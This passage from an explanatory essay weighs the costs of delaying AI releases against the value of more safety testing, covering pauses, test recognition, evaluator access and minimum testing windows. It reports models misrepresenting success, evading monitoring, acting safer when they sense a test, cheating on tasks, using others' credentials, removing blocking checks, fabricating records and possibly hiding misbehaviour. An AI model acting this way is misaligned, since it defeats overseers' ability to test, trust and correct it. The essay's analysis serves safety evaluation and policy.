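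The loss is about 0.37% of five-year service, compared with 13% for the plan that reduces the risk to 2%. That plan loses about 12 times as much service for each percentage point of risk it removes, so the first steps towards safer development sacrifice much less service than later ones for the same reduction in risk. But a 51% chance of losing control of AI is still very high, and getting well below it in these examples requires a delay.

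### Idle computers and unused time

Another objection is that a pause would waste expensive computers. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal avoids this by requiring companies to use all their computing power for outside customers, who would get more service from existing models. Under Gan's plans, the spare capacity would go to safety research. Machines would sit idle only if a company had too few customers and too little useful safety work to fill them.

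Unused capacity could still be dangerous later. The AI Futures Project calls it "dry tinder" because development could become extremely fast once an international agreement ended. Bostrom also lists this risk among the ways a pause could backfire.

Gan's results are more mixed. If a developer pauses for 12 months at the start, learns nothing about safety, and resumes with much more computing power, the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points because the developer spends less time exposed to the most dangerous levels of capability. If the pause begins after month 12.8, the exposure while waiting outweighs this benefit and the risk rises.

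The early result depends on step hazard being the same however fast a developer advances. Rushing might make each advance more dangerous, perhaps because staff have no time to examine one model before training the next. The catch-up could then cancel the benefit. The Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI resumed hacking tests before it understood an earlier warning, is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

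### The people who cannot wait

Delay also postpones whatever good advanced AI would do. Amodei feels this objection himself, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the fullest case that waiting would lead to deaths. He compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough, and superintelligence might provide it. Counting only the interests of people now alive, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence raises their life expectancy as long as the probability of catastrophe is below about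 97%.

An invented example shows how the figure can be so high. Someone with 40 years left might live 1,000 years with the help of superintelligence. A 4% chance of surviving the launch then gives an average of 40 years, so a risk of up to 96% would not lower this person's life expectancy.

The decision about pace is whether to launch superintelligence now or a year later. Waiting is the better choice much more often in this comparison than in the previous calculation, which compared launching superintelligence with never having it. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay saves more lives than are lost during it if it raises the chance of surviving the launch by more than 0.75% of its current value. When the risk of not surviving is 75%, the delay has to lower that risk by only about 0.2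 percentage points. In Gan's examples, a year's delay lowers it by 28 to 73 points. Waiting is no longer better once safety research has slowed so much that another year brings less than the required improvement.

Bostrom's fuller models include safety progress, people's preference for earlier benefits, and differences in quality of life. For many settings, the best plan is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. His position is therefore closer to Amodei's than the surgery comparison suggests, though he favors a later, shorter delay.

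His conclusions depend on whose interests count. In a note at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he left out the view that gives priority to minimising existential risk. On that view, a small reduction in risk is worth a much longer wait, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader expected people to quote the calculation in support of acceleration despite such caveats. The reply was that the interests of people now alive are one part of a wider moral judgement, and that it is useful to know what those interests imply on their own.

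## Where does the costing break down?

The models in the previous sections need a number for every term, as does the simple rule that another week of testing is worth its cost while p × d × H > C. Some of these numbers are merely hard to estimate, but others concern events that have never happened or come from companies that gain by exaggerating them.

### Disasters with no track record

Common, minor failures are fairly easy to measure. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. The agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. With that many sessions, the random error on each figure is about 0.3 percentage points either way.

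Nobody has a comparable record for a disaster that costs trillions of dollars. None of the 223 model releases in Keenable's count caused one, but at 95% confidence, that only rules out a chance higher than about 1.3% per release. Even this limit assumes future models will be no more dangerous than past ones.

An example shows how much can depend on the missing number. In the first section, another week of testing was worth $10 million for a model with a p of 0.005. If waiting costs society $83 million a week, releasing the model is clearly better. Now suppose there is also a tiny chance of a second flaw that would do $10 trillion of damage, and that a week of testing again has a 0.2 chance of finding it:

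| Chance of the $10 trillion flaw (invented) | Value of another week of testing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | Release |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $12 million | Release |
| 1 in 100,000 | $30 million | Release |
| 1 in 10,000 | $210 million | Wait |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2 billion | Wait |

The decision changes when the chance of such a disaster is about one in 27,000 per release. To show from experience alone that the chance is below even one in 10,000, developers would need about 30,000 releases in a row without one. At one release every four days, that would take more than 300 years.

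The average size of the harm can be just as uncertain. Suppose that every serious flaw does at least $10 million of damage, and that the chance of reaching a given amount of damage falls tenfold each time the amount rises a hundredfold. One flaw in 100 then does at least $100 billion of damage. If damage can never exceed $100 billion, the average is about $2 billion, but if it can reach $10 trillion, the average is about $20 billion. A record of ten incidents would have a 90% chance of including none that reached $100 billion, so it would give little indication of which average is right.

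A huge possible loss does not always justify more testing. If a week of testing had a 0.002 chance of finding the $10 trillion flaw, waiting would be worthwhile only if the chance of the flaw were at least about one in 270. Better safeguards might then reduce the danger more than another week of testing would. If people can include any disaster in the calculation without evidence, anyone can justify a delay by naming a larger disaster.

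### When another week teaches evaluators little

More testing helps only if a flawed model behaves differently from a sound one during the tests. If a flawed model always recognises a test and behaves well, d is zero and a clean result is no evidence of safety. In the first section's example, p would stay at 5% after four clean weeks. A developer that believed d was 0.2 would have delayed the release by four weeks and wrongly concluded that p had fallen to about 2%.

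Models are already fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests. Given one record of a test and one of real use, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best. These results don't show whether models think about this unprompted or act on it.

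The evidence on how recognising a test changes models' behaviour is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test measured whether agents respected warnings, and the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

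The models' success seems to have depended most on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. An agent that mistakes a real warning for a planted trick has a reason to ignore it. In a further experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. The test only approximated real situations, and all the models came from one company.

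Other results suggest the opposite. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes hazardous tasks for AI-controlled robots, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models also behaved more safely when they suspected a test. Suspicion may not be why, because some scenarios may have been both easier to recognise as tests and easier to handle safely. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a test but carried out the task anyway.

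peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, changed only the instructions. When a line at the start of the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days, used a single test environment for the comparison and calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, an obvious test could make the newer model look much more honest than it is.

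A developer therefore cannot apply a standard correction for test recognition. Evaluators will overestimate p and may delay a release needlessly if models behave worse in tests than in real use, but they will miss flaws if models behave better in tests. Running the same test more often doesn't correct either error. With a success rate of about 46%, going from 100 attempts to 400 reduces the margin of error from about ten percentage points to five, but a 25-point gap between test and real behaviour would remain.

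Counting how often a model mentions being tested is not enough either. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16% of Apollo Research's samples, down from 43% for an earlier checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have noticed fewer tests, or only mentioned them less. Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that they recognize tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test seemed to affect a specific choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of whether this made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

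*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* recommends keeping information about evaluations out of training, suppressing models' awareness of them, and making tests more realistic. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that newer models may recognise a test environment that seemed realistic to older ones. Evaluators therefore have to redo some of the work for each generation, and another week is most useful if they spend it building new environments.

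A saturated test, on which most models already score near the maximum, reveals little about a new model, even if no company has trained on the test. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95%, companies may be doing such training.

Current tests still find problems. In OpenAI's adversarial audits, automated agents use large amounts of computing power to search for failures. Infobae reports that these audits found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat in pursuit of long-term goals beyond their immediate task.

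### The same result with several meanings

Even when a test runs as planned, evaluators may disagree about what the score means. METR's estimate of the task length GPT-5.6 Sol could manage ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the lower estimate puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and the higher one is nearly seven full-time working weeks. If a safety rule applied to models that could complete a 40-hour task half the time, the scoring method would determine whether it covered GPT-5.6 Sol.

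How to count cheating depends on what someone wants to measure. A company that wants to know how much honest programming the model can do should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about a model that achieves its goals by any available means has reason to count some cheating as success. But counting all of it would overstate the danger, because a trick that works in METR's test environment might not work elsewhere. METR also suspects that its prompts and task instructions influenced how often the model cheated.

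Fewer visible problems in a later model could be a good or a bad sign. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed, because this suggested OpenAI would also detect more serious misalignment. If future models showed far less bad behaviour, METR might worry more, because those models could have learned to hide it.

This makes some of the latest results hard to interpret. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan measured how often models pursued a high score instead of doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The low rates may reflect better training, and they still help compare models on the same tasks. But peralice's experiment with Fable 5.2 is a reason to check whether a low rate persists when a model has no sign that it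 is being tested.

### A cost that depends on rivals

A developer cannot know its cost of waiting without predicting what its rivals will do. Suppose two companies have similar models, and another week of testing would spare each $50 million in expected losses. Waiting costs a company $30 million if its rival also waits, but $80 million if the rival releases its model and takes some of its customers. Each company should therefore wait if it expects the other to wait, and release if it expects the other to release. The same $50 million estimate can justify either outcome, although both companies would be better off if both waited.

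The estimate of C also comes mainly from the developer, which has the sales forecasts and benefits from a high figure if it wants permission to release. In the earlier estimates for OpenAI, a 28-day delay cost between $304 million and $537 million, or $76 million to $134 million a week, depending on the revenue figure used. If another week of testing were worth $100 million, the choice of revenue figure alone would decide the release, because testing would be worthwhile at the lowest estimate but not at the highest. The highest estimate used a revenue figure that later proved wrong.

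A regulator could compare a company's estimate with its accounts and with what it tells investors, whom it would not want to alarm by exaggerating the cost of a delay. People who want a delay have an incentive to exaggerate p or H. Their claims are often harder to check because there is no published record of disasters that testing prevented.

### Danger before the release date

The rule applies to the decision to release a model, but some of the danger comes earlier. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn has said that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", according to Axios. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) had already argued that companies would use the most advanced systems internally first, and that this would be a key source of both risks and benefits. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) lists several dangers that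 a test just before release does little or nothing to prevent. Someone could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or the model could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company.

If 40% of the $10 billion in possible harm would happen before the public release, testing just before release could prevent at most $6 billion. The week of testing in the first section's starting case would then be worth $60 million instead of $100 million. The same week would still be worth $100 million if it came before staff began to use the model, and it would probably cost less because no customers would be waiting for the model yet.

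The formula still works despite this objection if developers apply it at several points, such as before a risky training run, before internal use and before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards for similar stages: sandboxes during research, monitoring during internal use and protection against misuse after release. But evaluators would need access much earlier, when the model is still changing. The calculation should also include the danger of the tests. If a week of hacking tests has a one-in-100 chance of causing a $500 million breach, its expected harm is $5 million, which belongs on the right-hand side with C.

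### Days that evaluators cannot buy

Estimating the value of another week of testing has little practical effect if the developer refuses to allow that week. Lawrence Chan blames short testing windows on access being voluntary, and he told Axios that limited access and expensive benchmarks seem to have the same cause. More funding for evaluators would not solve that problem. In the first section's example, a second team was worth $50 million, but nobody can spend that money on testing a model the developer won't share.

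SecureBio's evaluation of OpenAI's Astra shows how little control evaluators have over testing time. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days, but SecureBio received four, a fifth of the 20 in the AEF-1 standard. SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its work. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

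A developer may also control what the public learns from the tests. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Other evaluators might soften findings to keep their access, which would make a calculation of p based on their published reports too low. Prices for evaluators' time can also be wrong if they come from queueing formulas, because developers can change release dates in response to each other.

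### Losses that do not add up

Adding C and H in dollars allows one person's gain to cancel another's loss. Suppose that waiting a week costs 100 million users 83 cents each, or $83 million in total, and prevents an expected $100 million of damage to a few hospitals whose computers would otherwise fail. Waiting has the better total. If the two amounts were reversed, releasing without the wait would have the better total, even though the hospitals would bear an expected $83 million of damage to save each user a dollar. A favourable total can therefore be unfair unless the winners compensate the losers. Companies and courts can arrange some of this compensation through insurance and liability, but not if the harm is too large for anyone to pay for.

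Averages are also less useful for irreversible losses, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI, because later gains can't make up for them. If each release had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 223 releases would be about 20%. Each developer might consider the risk from its own release acceptable while society faced a much larger one.

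Waiting keeps more options open than releasing does. During a delay, a rival's incident or a new testing method could reveal a flaw that the planned tests would miss. After release, it may be too late to act on that discovery, especially if the developer has published the weights. The rule can include this benefit if d covers every way of discovering the flaw during the delay, but d is then much harder to estimate because it includes discoveries that nobody has planned.

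### Alternatives to a single price

Break-even analysis avoids the need for an exact value of p. It asks how likely the flaw would have to be to justify another week:

**break-even p = C/(d × H)**

If C is $83 million, d is 0.2 and H is $10 billion, the break-even p is about 4%. Experts who all think the chance is well above 4%, or all think it is well below, can agree on a decision without agreeing on a number. But they still need values for d, H and C. The method also helps less with extreme harms, since few people can judge whether a disaster is more or less likely than one in 27,000.

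When several terms are uncertain, it is more honest to give a range than a single estimate. Suppose p is between 0.005 and 0.05, d is between 0.05 and 0.2, and H is between $1 billion and $10 billion. Another week of testing is then worth between $250,000 and $100 million. If waiting costs $150 million, the developer can release without settling any disagreements about these values. If waiting costs $20 million, the decision depends on those disagreements, and someone still has to make it. A regulator that always planned for the worst case would also have to decide which disasters were too unlikely to include.

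A minimum testing window does not require anyone to estimate p, H or C for each model, so a developer cannot shorten it by exaggerating its losses. If every company must follow it, rivals gain less from rushing. It would probably need legal force, since SecureBio got no more than four days under a voluntary standard of 20. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told NPR that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

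A minimum testing window delays safe models as long as dangerous ones. Extending the window from five to 20 business days adds three weeks, which would cost society $249 million in the earlier example. For a minor update with a p of 0.0005, those three weeks of testing would be worth only about $2.4 million. Exempting minor updates would reduce this waste if developers could not use the exemptions for major models. A minimum window also does not ensure that evaluators use the time well.

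Under a fixed danger threshold, the delay depends on the model, but someone has to measure the danger. Gan makes a similar distinction between rules for slowing AI development. Under a limit on the monthly chance of catastrophe, the delay varies to keep the risk constant. Fixed shares of computing power keep the dates constant, so the risk varies. A minimum testing window also fixes the delay and leaves the remaining risk uncertain. Regulators have to choose whether the delay or the risk will be uncertain.

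The last alternative is to report risk and lost service separately, without converting one into the other. Gan gives the probability of catastrophe and the percentage of service lost. Readers can then see what each plan would mean for safety and for customers, although the risk figures still depend on how productive safety research is, which has not been measured.

Reporting risk and lost service separately also makes it easy to reject a plan that is worse on both. If one plan has a 10% risk and loses 5% of service, nobody should choose a second plan that has a 12% risk and loses 8%. But if the second plan lost only 3% of service, someone would have to decide whether the two extra percentage points of risk mattered more than the two points of service saved. Separate figures leave that judgement to the people responsible for the decision.

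### Why do the calculation anyway?

A developer that refuses to put a price on risk still has to decide when to release. If it accepts the earlier figures for C, d and H, releasing the model makes sense only if p is below about 4%. Its staff, directors or regulators can then ask whether anyone believes p is that low. Without the calculation, a confident statement that the model is safe enough could hide a disagreement about any of the four terms.

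The calculation can also identify decisions that hardly depend on the uncertain numbers. METR's 11-week project at Anthropic cost an estimated $426,000 in salaries. If p is 0.05 and H is $10 billion, a project of that size that didn't delay the release would need to raise the chance of finding a flaw by less than a tenth of a percentage point to pay for itself. If p and H were both ten times smaller, it would need to raise the chance by about 8.5 points. Extra testing capacity can therefore be a good investment even when nobody can say whether the release should wait.

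Written estimates can improve over time. If developers recorded p, the estimated chance that a model has a serious flaw, before every release, outsiders could later check how often such flaws appeared. About one in 20 models with an estimated p of 5% should turn out to have one. If one in five did, regulators would have reason to distrust the next estimate. This check could take a few years for common flaws, but there would never be enough releases to check the estimate for a disaster with a chance of one in 27,000.
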